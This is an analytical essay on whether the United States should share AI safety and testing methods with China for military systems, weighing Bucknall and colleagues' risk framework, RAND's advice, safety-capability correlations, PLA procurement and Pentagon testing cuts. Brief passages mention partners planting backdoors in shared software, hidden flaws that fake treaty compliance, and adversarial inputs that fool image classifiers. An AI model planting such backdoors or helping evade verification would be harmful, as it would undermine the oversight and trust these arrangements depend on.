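Doubts about cooperation do not follow party lines. After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor (*Can the US and China really talk AI?*) that he would be "very wary" of a channel on AI, because he was not sure China could be trusted and thought intellectual property theft likely. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek an agreement with China that included common rules for testing advanced AI, according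 to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal objected because of competition and theft. Neither argued that unreliable AI was holding back Chinese weapons, and their objections don't depend on that claim.

### Which steps can evidence settle?

The technical argument assumes that commanders will wait for weapons they can trust, and the record of what militaries have fielded can help to show whether they do. Some evidence suggests they won't. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told commanders in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. (Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.) If China's commanders think the same way, withholding test methods will delay their weapons less than the argument assumes.

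Researchers could check whether assurance creates trust in a weapon by looking at cases where new test results changed a decision to approve one. To find out whether outside help gets a weapon fielded sooner, they would need to know what was delaying it and how long the recipient would have taken to develop the same method alone. Past transfers between rivals offer some evidence on both points, and on whether the recipient used the help as the sharer intended.

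The claim that working weapons do more harm than accidents is only partly a matter of fact. Accident rates can in principle be measured, but the chance of war has to be forecast, and a government must also decide how much weight to give people outside its own country. Two governments with identical estimates could choose differently if one counted the deaths of foreign fishermen and the other counted only its own soldiers.

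## The case for sharing some kinds of safety work and not others

Governments can share some kinds of safety work with rivals and withhold others. For example, advocates of selective sharing would give a rival a lock for its drones but withhold a fog simulation, though much safety work is harder to sort into what to share and what to withhold.

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues proposed a way to judge which safety work to share with rivals. They described four risks of cooperating and assessed four areas of civilian AI safety research against them.

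### Four risks and four areas

Joint work might advance the global frontier, meaning the most that any AI system can do. If American and Chinese researchers found a better way to train image classifiers, anyone who read their paper could use it. Joint work might also advance only the rival. If one side already had the fog simulation and shared it, only the other side's drones would improve.

A project might also expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid may have to explain the grid's weak points to their partners. Finally, a partner might use the project for sabotage, for example by putting a backdoor into shared software.

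The table shows how these risks apply to each area. Verification here mainly means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, including whether a state is keeping an agreement. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules on which incidents to report. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are methods for measuring a system's abilities and safety.

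| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely, because it confirms claims and doesn't improve systems. Formal verification may reveal properties that developers didn't know about. | Often avoidable, because the parties can limit checks to facts they all know. | Possible, because the work may require knowledge of each side's chips, and inspectors may see a data centre's security. | Possible, because a hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance. |
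| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics, because protocols write down existing knowledge. | Minimal where both sides already have the knowledge. | Avoidable if the parties leave out sensitive topics and details. | No direct opening, because nobody needs access to an AI system. A state may still bend the rules in its own favour. |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general research tools also help developers build more capable systems. | Possible, but partners on a shared system have a better chance of noticing. | Possible if the work builds on national infrastructure. General testing software carries little risk. | Considerable, because partners could misuse shared computers or plant backdoors. |
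| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, because tests measure systems and don't improve them. A hard test can still become a target for developers. | Possible, because methods that draw out a system's best performance can improve it, and scores can guide development. | High for subjects such as cyberattacks, low for subjects such as biased text. | Low for a jointly written test, higher if partners get access to each other's models. |

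Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rule out cooperation on any of the four.

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because an inspector can confirm a claim without learning much else. For example, an inspector could check whether a developer trained a model on one named dataset and learn only that, whereas a full account of the training data could reveal a great deal. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what inspections revealed. States let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the others could see.

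The main weakness of joint verification is that a hidden flaw in the tools could let one side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two sides don't need chips they both trust, which would remove one place to hide such a flaw.

The areas are broad, so a risky one can contain safer projects. Evaluations can help a rival improve its models, but general software for running tests probably helps less. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar exception for tests of the systems that monitor and control an AI model, rather than the model itself. For the drone, such a test could check whether a separate monitor detects a drop in visibility, without measuring how well the classifier recognises tanks.

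### RAND's simpler rule

RAND suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China altogether and instead discussing how to manage AI. Suitable topics include risk-management frameworks, which set out how an organisation finds and handles the dangers of its AI systems. NIST and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance each have one. The two countries could also discuss how to run a safety institute or where to draw "red lines", the levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for greater concern.

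RAND also discusses incident reporting, an area where the United States might learn from China. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design a reporting system.

An official can apply this rule without estimating how much a technique would improve a rival's weapons. American officers could tell their Chinese counterparts which drone failures they report and to whom, but not how they simulate fog. However, the rule also excludes technical work that would do little for a weapon, such as hardware that proves how much computing power a developer used, or a lock on a drone's weapons.

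### Measuring the overlap

RAND's rule does not address how much a shared technique improves the recipient's systems, a question anyone who shares technical work has to answer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asked safety researchers to report such "capabilities externalities" alongside their safety results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) then measured the correlation between safety and capability scores.

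They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical knowledge, into one capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

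About half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. For example, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's answers match what people prefer. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5%, so it is hard to tell whether a model with a higher MT-Bench score is safer or just more capable. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models got worse safety scores. The correlation was −87.5% for biological weapons, because more capable models knew more that could help an attacker.

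The results also depended on how researchers measured safety. Calibration is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in chat models. A different measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

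where c is the confidence that the system reports and p is the share of its answers that are right at that level of confidence. Lower scores are better. The (p − c)² part measures calibration, and the p(1 − p) part shrinks as the system becomes more accurate.

Suppose that the drone's classifier reports 97% confidence on every image in fog but gets only 60% right. Its Brier score is (0.60 − 0.97)² + 0.60 × 0.40, or about 0.38. If engineers correct the reported confidence to 60%, the score falls to 0.24. The classifier is no more accurate, but the drone's operator now knows not to trust it in fog. If the engineers instead retrain the classifier until it gets 97% right, the score falls to about 0.03, and the recipient has a much better weapon. Someone deciding what to share who looked only at the Brier score would count both changes as progress on calibration.

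So better calibration can reduce accidents without improving the drone's vision. Better calibration still has some military value, because a commander could send the drone into fog and let it attack only when its confidence is high.

These correlations compare different models, so they are limited evidence about the effect of any one technique. Newer models tend to get more training and more safety work, so both scores can rise together even if the safety work adds nothing to ability.

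The safety tests have their own problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, and one well-known bias test agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Small samples of models can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents across seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 (on a scale from −1 to 1) to 0.02 when they used 18 models.

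Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, models that followed instructions better were generally safer, though the benefit was partial. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found little benefit from greater capability within two families of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

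A more direct approach is to test the same model before and after safety training. Researchers call any loss of performance a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning as

Δ = J(after) − J(before),

where J is the model's reasoning performance. A negative Δ means that the model has paid a tax, and a positive Δ would be a capability externality.

The amount of ability a model loses when it is made safer varies widely. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported a significant loss of reasoning ability on three benchmarks after safety training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), aligning one model more strongly with human preferences cut its score on a set of mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5, but another model's score fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic examples to a model's early training data had only a marginal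 effect on general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

The safety techniques that are least dangerous to share may be the ones a rival is most likely to ignore. A technique with a heavy tax makes the rival's system safer but slightly less capable, which appeals to the country sharing it but gives the rival's military little reason to adopt it. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with a low tax.

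### What each technique gives a weapons programme

These studies didn't test weapons, and a technique that adds nothing to a chat model's mathematics score could still matter in battle. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) divides an AI agent's safety into competence (doing the task), restraint (staying within its authority) and resistance (rejecting an opponent's attempts to control it). Competence and resistance make a weapon more effective. Restraint is the best candidate for sharing, because it concerns what the weapon must not do.

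**Training on human feedback** mostly adds competence. In a military, it would be more suitable for an assistant that helps officers plan operations than for the drone's classifier. It makes the assistant safer by teaching it to refuse unlawful orders and to ask about unclear ones. But the same training makes the assistant better at giving officers what they want, and RAND points out that developers can use it to instil whatever values they choose, including Communist Party ideology. Anyone sharing the method can't share the safety gain without the added competence. They could share examples of requests the assistant should refuse, although the recipient would decide whether to use them.

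**Robustness to altered inputs** includes two similar-looking problems that gave opposite results when Ren and colleagues tested 63 image classifiers. One test used unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. Scores on it correlated 97.9% with accuracy on ordinary photographs, so this kind of robustness was almost the same as being a good classifier. Robustness to fog probably belongs in this category, since fog is a natural difficulty and not an attack. The other test used small, calculated changes to the pixels. Scores on that test correlated −41.8% with accuracy on ordinary photographs, so more accurate classifiers tended to be easier to fool.

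By that measure, protection against calculated attacks can be separated from general ability but not from military performance. The resistance that stops a criminal from tricking the drone into hitting a bus also stops whoever shared the protection from fooling the drone in wartime.

**Interpretability** research studies how a trained system reaches its outputs. It might reveal that the classifier recognises military vehicles partly by the muddy tracks around them, and would therefore mistake a tractor in a wet field for a tank. Commanders could then keep the drone away from farmland, and engineers could retrain the classifier, as they could with the results of a fog test. RAND notes that interpretability discoveries have also, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs for AI systems. Such designs especially help developers who have trouble buying advanced chips, as Chinese developers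 do under American export controls. Nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to them, so anyone sharing interpretability research can't easily hold those discoveries back.

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** measure whether a model can help with something like a cyberattack. A government can use the results to restrict a model before criminals get hold of it. But the same test gives a military cyber unit a score to improve, and good evaluators also know how to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks. Rivals could get some of the safety benefit with less military benefit by agreeing on which abilities are too dangerous to release, while each side keeps its test questions and methods for drawing out performance to itself.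 Bucknall and colleagues also cite early evidence that partners can run tests in secure environments that keep the test data private.

**Formal verification** can be separable if it is applied to the ordinary software that decides whether the drone may fire. Engineers might prove that this software never permits a shot outside a set area or without an operator's code, whereas no current method could prove that the classifier will never mistake a bus for a tank. Such a proof adds restraint without improving the drone's aim. The work can still help the recipient, because a failed proof can reveal an error that engineers then correct, and a successful one may give commanders the confidence to field the drone.

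**Test-range methods** are among the hardest to separate because, as in the fog example, the recipient can use what it finds both to avoid accidents and to improve the weapon. These methods include the fog simulation, ways of choosing which conditions to test, and instruments that record why a drone missed. The sender could share only tests of restraint, such as whether the drone stops firing when an operator orders it to.

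**Fail-safe behaviour when a communications link is lost** is easier to divide into work to share and work to withhold. A drone that loses radio contact might hover, land, fly home or carry on with its mission. Requiring it to hold fire and fly home makes it less likely to cross a border or shoot at a ship while nobody can call it back. The rule is a few lines of text and gives the drone no new ability.

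Carrying out the rule is harder. If an enemy is jamming satellite signals as well as the radio, the drone needs another way to navigate home, such as matching what its camera sees to a stored map. The same navigation system could guide it to a target. A sharer could therefore recommend the rule and leave the recipient to build the navigation system. The recipient may still hesitate, because a rival that knows the rule also knows it can send the drone home by jamming the radio.

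### Does the ranking carry over to weapons?

Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of civilian research, and military TEVV doesn't fit neatly into any one of them. A standard that requires a fog test is a protocol, one of the easier areas for cooperation, but the fog test itself is an evaluation. Protocols seem safe to share because they record what both sides already know, but militaries know much less about each other's testing than civilian scientists know about each other's. To agree on a detailed standard, each side might have to reveal which failures worry it. For example, if a standard requires drones to work only when visibility is above 500 metres, an opponent learns to attack when visibility is lower.

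With civilian evaluations, partners can reduce the risk by choosing a harmless subject, such as whether a model writes biased text. That works less well for the drone, because its engineers could reuse findings from harmless-sounding civilian projects. For example, CSET has suggested joint research on topics including standards for autonomous vehicles, and the drone's engineers could reuse much of what partners learned about cameras and fog while testing driverless cars.

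Compliance verification has the opposite problem, because it carries less risk but may not address the accidents that supporters of sharing want to prevent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many AI agreements, particularly rules for AI in data centres, without speculative advances in technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors can check now or soon, including how much computing power developers use, roughly where the computers are and where training data came from. A neighbouring state could not tell from these checks whether a drone would stray in fog. Inspectors could examine the drone itself, but its owner could change the software after they left.

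Non-technical help may also speed up fielding. RAND concedes that some of its own topics could have the seatbelts-and-brakes effect. Suppose two militaries exchange reports of drone accidents, and one learns that ice on a sensor has sent several of the other's drones off course. It can fix the same fault in its own drones before their first winter and field them sooner. Even verification can encourage wider use. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* promotes it as one of the missing tools for "secure and widespread AI adoption". The paper is about AI in general, but a military that can prove nobody has tampered with its systems also has more reason to rely on them.

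Standards also carry a political risk, because a state can use them to favour its own industry. Bucknall and colleagues write that a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism, but that this has given Chinese actors cover to impose standards on foreign companies in China that Chinese actors had largely pushed through an international body. They call such misuse the exception and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well. A military standard would give states a stronger motive to interfere. For example, a country whose drones fail in fog could press for a test that leaves fog out.

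Another limitation is that the framework compares risks but doesn't measure benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues leave to future work. A government that shared only the work ranked least risky could end up preventing few military accidents. Watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures, for example, fall within the verification area but wouldn't keep a drone out of another country's airspace. The rule for lost links is more promising, because a drone that nobody can call back is especially dangerous near a border, and telling a rival to bring it home doesn't help the drone find a target.

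## Does unreliable AI slow rivals' fielding?

The case for withholding test methods assumes that a rival's army would wait for the tests before fielding a system. Imbrie and Kania left open whether it would, and the answer is still uncertain because armies rarely explain why they approved one system and held back another. The indirect evidence differs by country. Chinese defence experts write about what worries them, and the Chinese military publishes some of its orders. Russia has sent unreliable machines into combat. The United States publishes its testing rules and its reasons for loosening them.

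### What worries Chinese defence experts

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, searched Chinese academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI terms with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". Bresnick read the 130 that dealt with military AI and recorded the problems named in the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. Authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Criticising the PLA openly can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA needed it.

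Many of the authors doubted that anyone could trust current AI in war. They feared that officers would reject advice from a system that could not explain it, that an enemy could fool image recognition with altered inputs, and that a loss of control could start or widen a war. Some expected AI weapons to hit civilians or Chinese troops. Bresnick concludes that soldiers would use such systems less effectively, or not at all. The argument for withholding help starts from the same claim.

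The authors saw testing as the way to build trust, and thought China was bad at it. They pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacked standards for them. Some wanted standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, or dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Others wanted each supplier to test its own component before the parts were combined, so that a drone would pass its own tests before it flew in a swarm. Bresnick counts weak standards and testing among the most serious obstacles the PLA faces.

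Chinese authors also often complained about their military's data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its records on paper. An army with few images of vehicles in fog has trouble both training the drone's classifier and testing it. A rival's fog simulation would help with both, and several Chinese authors recommend simulated data for this reason.

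Bresnick nevertheless suggests that Washington and Beijing discuss standards for testing military AI, in the hope of improving mutual understanding and slowing an arms race. Someone who favours withholding safety help from rivals could read the same findings as a list of subjects to avoid discussing with Beijing.

The findings show that some Chinese experts care about reliability, but not that they can stop a weapon from being fielded, and Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. Search terms such as "strategic stability" probably favoured articles about danger, yet more than half of the 130 articles did not discuss obstacles. Writers who did discuss them generally still wanted China to develop the weapons, and Bresnick cites only one author who explicitly urged caution in using military AI.

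### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchase requests reflect the PLA's decisions more closely than journal articles do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on systems for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. Many buyers wanted delivery within three to six months and offered small budgets. None of the requests was for a major weapon.

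Probasco and colleagues think that many of the orders were for prototypes, so an army that set those deadlines may still care whether its AI works. An army buys a prototype to find out whether it works, so it has no reason to ask for proof beforehand.

Some of the requests set strict limits on error. One specified cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Another buyer wanted a deepfake detector and three benchmark datasets for measuring how well detection worked. At least some PLA buyers require reliability in their orders and pay for tests. But most of the camera orders were for guarding bases, and they don't show what the PLA would demand of a weapon.

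The PLA may also accept AI that another army would reject. According to Probasco and colleagues, it sees AI that helps commanders make decisions as a way to make up for its officers' weaknesses. In a hypothetical case, a program that picks the wrong target once in 15 attempts would appeal to a general whose officers are wrong once in ten, but not to one whose officers are wrong once in 30.

More recent orders show the PLA turning to commercial language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents over six months had included requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify all of those that Jamestown had seen. By April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*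 described the PLA as actively adopting such models. DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks evidently did not deter the PLA, although an army probably cares more about whether a model's answers are right than about whether it refuses harmful requests.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the orders led to working systems or how well any of them performed. The PLA clearly wants AI quickly, but how it handles a system that fails its tests is still unknown.

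### Russia's tolerance for failure

The Uran-9, a small remote-controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon, is the best-known of the unmanned ground vehicles that Russia sent to Syria. In 2018 it repeatedly lost contact with its operators and had trouble firing on the move, as a Russian military researcher told a conference that year. Russia accepted it into service in early 2019.

The Uran-9's faults were in its radio link and machinery, so its deployment shows that Russia tolerates failure in general, but not that it tolerates unproven AI. Combat also served as a test that revealed faults Russian engineers had not found in exercises. An army that learns this way has less need of a rival's test methods.

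Russia has used machines in Ukraine that do some of the operator's work. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia was flying the V2U, an attack drone that uses computer vision to look for targets. A drone like this flies once and is lost whether or not it hits, which changes how reliable it has to be. If each drone costs $2,000 and one in five hits its target, a hit costs $10,000. Raising the rate to two in five would halve that cost, but if $10,000 is already cheaper than a missile, the army has no reason to wait for the improvement.

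Withholding help would therefore do little to delay cheap drones that an army uses over enemy territory. The same army might insist on much better evidence of reliability for an aircraft that carries a crew or flies over its own troops. Russia's sensitivity to reliability may therefore vary from system to system, because so much depends on how serious a failure would be and who would suffer from it.

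### American rules and the pressure for speed

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense requires extensive testing and review of all its weapons, and its directive on autonomy requires senior officials to also review certain autonomous ones. It is hard to tell how much this extra review has delayed fielding. The defence news site Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement indicating that no weapon had been required to go through it, either because no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or because any that did received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous.

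In 2025 the Pentagon reduced its capacity for independent testing. Its operational test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the services that buy them. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Pete Hegseth cut the office to 45 people, 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 94, of whom 82 were civilians and 12 were military personnel. Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cut could speed up fielding but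 might remove critical independent oversight.

Hegseth went further in the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he ordered officials to measure how fast the leading AI projects deploy their systems. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

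He also wants the military to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each version. The invented army that flies two test missions a week in fog would finish eight in four weeks. Even if none failed, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three missions in ten would fail (0.69<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.05), far short of its target of one in 100. If a new version arrived every month, the army might never be able to show that it had met the target, because old results are weak evidence about a changed system. The 30-day rule covers general-purpose models, not the software in every weapon, but the same strategy calls for AI agents that help with decisions all the way to a strike.

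The rules on autonomous weapons are changing too. Besides the update to the autonomy directive, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update's stated aim, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A month earlier Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could now do and partly because of lessons from fighting Iran. He also said it should allow for different levels of risk. The administration was asking for $55 billion for the group that develops autonomous weapons, up from $225 million, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*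 (2026). Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set deadlines for it two months later.

American leaders still want reliable AI. The president's memorandum also requires contractors to supply AI that performs reliably, and legally required testing continues. But the United States, which has some of the strictest published rules, has shown that a government can decide to wait less before fielding AI. China's generals could make the same choice, especially if they think the Americans already have.

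### Does less testing make an army weaker?

A week after the June memorandum, Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update to the rules could put American troops, allies and partners at risk (Gallego 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He is concerned about the danger to the military that rushes, because its own forces are closest to its weapons, as in the Patriot shootdowns.

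An enemy can make unreliable AI more dangerous by exploiting its faults. If a thousand drones run the same software, they all have the same fault, so an opponent who discovers that smoke blinds one of them can soon blind the rest. The mistakes of a thousand human pilots would vary more. Some of Bresnick's Chinese authors similarly called vulnerability to specialised attacks the Achilles' heel of AI systems.

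Hegseth responds that soldiers may also die because a weapon they need is still being tested. This argument is most convincing during a war, when each month of delay has victims and each mission produces new data. In peacetime, nobody benefits from having the weapon months earlier, and no enemy is exposing its faults. An army that skips tests may therefore save time it doesn't need, and it won't notice the faults until a war begins.

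### Chips, data and organisation

Even if an army insists on reliability, something else may be delaying its fielding of AI. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, notes that China still depends on foreign chips for the computing power behind advanced AI. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Bresnick also notes that the PLA may not have enough skilled staff. Its centralised decision-making could also limit how well it uses AI advice, since a better plan is of little use to a junior officer who must wait for orders.

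The Chinese authors Bresnick cites also worried about poor sensors and weak communications. They feared that jamming would cut drones off from their operators and that radio links could not carry enough video. Doctrine is unsettled too. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had published no official concept for fighting with AI, although its leaders had made such warfare the goal of its modernisation.

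The PLA seems to have less trouble finding AI suppliers than it once did. CSET studied 338 organisations that supply the PLA with AI and found that nearly three-quarters were firms with no declared state ownership. Those firms won 764 contracts, more than any other type of supplier. But many PLA buyers still require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some new companies.

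A simple model shows why these other constraints matter. If an army works on everything at once, it can field the drone only when the slowest task is finished:

time to fielding = max(assurance, data, chips, …).

Suppose an army needs 24 months to assure a drone, 18 to collect training data and 12 to obtain chips, and does all three at the same time. A test method that cuts assurance to 12 months saves only six months, because the army still has to wait for the data. A fog simulation that cuts assurance by the same amount, but also produces training images and so cuts data collection to ten months, saves a full year. Two kinds of help that shorten assurance equally can therefore have quite different effects on the date of fielding. Help with assurance does almost nothing for an army that is short of chips or whose officers cannot act on the system's output.

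### What China can do without help

Withholding also achieves less if the rival can test its systems without help, and China can already do this for language models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published its own evaluation of 18 models in seven risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and AI systems that copy themselves. None crossed the laboratory's "red line" for intolerable risk, but most crossed a lower warning line for persuasion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also runs safety tests on Chinese models.

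The Shanghai results suggest that the general method of testing for dangerous abilities is no longer worth much effort to keep secret, although particular test questions or ways of drawing out a model's best performance may be.

Many test tools are also free to download. The British government's AI institute released Inspect, its software for evaluating language models, in 2024. In 2019 the American researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with fog, snow, blur and other defects added at five levels of severity. A Chinese engineer can use the same code to add these defects to pictures of trucks.

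The engineer would still not know whether the drone was safe to fly. Artificial fog on a photograph may look quite unlike real fog through a particular camera at 2,000 metres, and only flights in real fog can show how much they differ. The engineer also needs reliably labelled pictures of the right vehicles, taken from the right height. An experienced military has this kind of data and the know-how to check a simulation against it, while a public website has neither. Hegseth's strategy lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among America's core advantages. Chinese authors name combat data as one of their main shortages.

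This suggests treating general testing advice differently from simulations refined with real data, rather than sharing or withholding all tests. Chinese engineers would learn almost nothing new from being told to test a classifier in increasing levels of fog, but a simulation that American engineers have corrected against thousands of real flights could save them years.

The American lead in AI models is a poor guide to how long that period would be. Probasco and colleagues judged in February 2026 that China trailed the United States in the most advanced models but was competitive in language models generally and a leader in facial recognition. The drone's classifier is more like facial recognition than a frontier chatbot. But Chinese developers often release models without publishing safety test results, so outsiders know less about their testing than about their models.

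### Three cases and what they mean for sharing

**Reliability is the bottleneck.** In this case, the drone is built and the crews are trained, but the commander is waiting for evidence that it works in fog. The argument for withholding help is correct here. Help brings fielding forward by nearly all the time it saves, and it prevents few accidents because the army would otherwise have kept the drone grounded. Anyone sharing safety work should withhold test methods and data, and should be careful even with standards, since a respected standard might be enough to convince the commander. Weapons that could kill an army's own troops or set off a nuclear crisis are the most likely to fit this case, at least in peacetime.

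The public evidence on China best fits the view that reliability is one of several constraints on fielding military AI. Chinese experts worry about trust and testing, but they also complain about data, sensors and communications, and the army is meanwhile buying prototypes. General help with testing would therefore speed up fielding less than it seems to. Whoever offers help needs to find out which obstacle would delay the recipient next, and to avoid help that removes two obstacles at once, as the fog simulation does. Shared definitions and incident reports would probably have very little effect on the fielding date.

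Some armies may field AI weapons whether or not they are reliable. Russia's cheap attack drones are the nearest example, and any army may do the same once it is losing a war. Withholding safety help from such an army doesn't delay fielding. Sharing it can still do harm, because the weapons are already in use and anything that improves their accuracy takes effect at once. Only help with restraint makes sense, such as a rule that sends a drone home when it loses contact. Even that works only if the army installs it, and an army that ignores its own tests may ignore a rival's advice.

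The same army can move from one case to another within days. The American waiver for urgent military need allows this, and other governments presumably have something similar. Suppose a sharer withholds its fog test and the rival's drone stays grounded for two years. Then a crisis begins, the rival's generals decide they can't wait, and the drone makes its first foggy flights over a disputed sea with both navies on alert. Withholding the test would have kept the drone grounded in peacetime, but the drone would then be flying untested where an accident could do the most harm.

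## Does making a technology safer lead to riskier use?

If the sharer had handed over its fog test two years earlier, each of those flights over the disputed sea would have been safer. But the rival might also have started flying much sooner, and with many more drones. Whether accidents rose or fell would then depend on how much safer each flight became and how many more flights the rival made.

### The break-even point

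Suppose a rival has n₀ drones in service, each with an accident rate of p₀ per month. After help with safety, the rate falls to p₁ and the number in service rises to n₁. Expected accidents are the number of drones times the rate, so they fall only if

n₁ × p₁ < n₀ × p₀, or equivalently n₁/n₀ < p₀/p₁.

In an invented example, a rival has 100 drones that cause four accidents per 1,000 drone-months, or 0.4 accidents a month. Safety assistance cuts the rate to one per 1,000. If the rival responds by expanding its fleet to 400 drones, it will again have 0.4 accidents a month. With 300 drones it would have fewer accidents than before (0.3 a month), and with 500 it would have more (0.5 a month).

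The rival's fleet may take years to reach 400 drones. If its factory adds ten a month, that takes 30 months, and until then there are fewer accidents than there would have been without help. The later increase in accidents cancels the earlier reduction only after 60 months. An army short of chips may never reach 400.

A commander might also take more risk with the same 100 drones, by flying them five times as often or sending them closer to other countries' ships. It is therefore better to let n stand for exposure, such as hours flown near foreign forces, than for the number of drones. Accidents can also become more serious, for example if the first 100 drones carried only cameras and the new ones carry missiles.

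If the drones were grounded before the help arrived, n₀ is zero, so no safety improvement can satisfy the condition. The condition also leaves out the harm that working drones would do in a war.

### Car drivers and racing drivers

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument about risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). American rules introduced in the 1960s required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other protection. Peltzman reasoned that drivers with less to fear from a crash would drive less carefully. He concluded from accident statistics that the rules had not reduced total road deaths, because more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall offset the lives saved inside cars.

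Later research gave this only partial support. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But in 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that stock-car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

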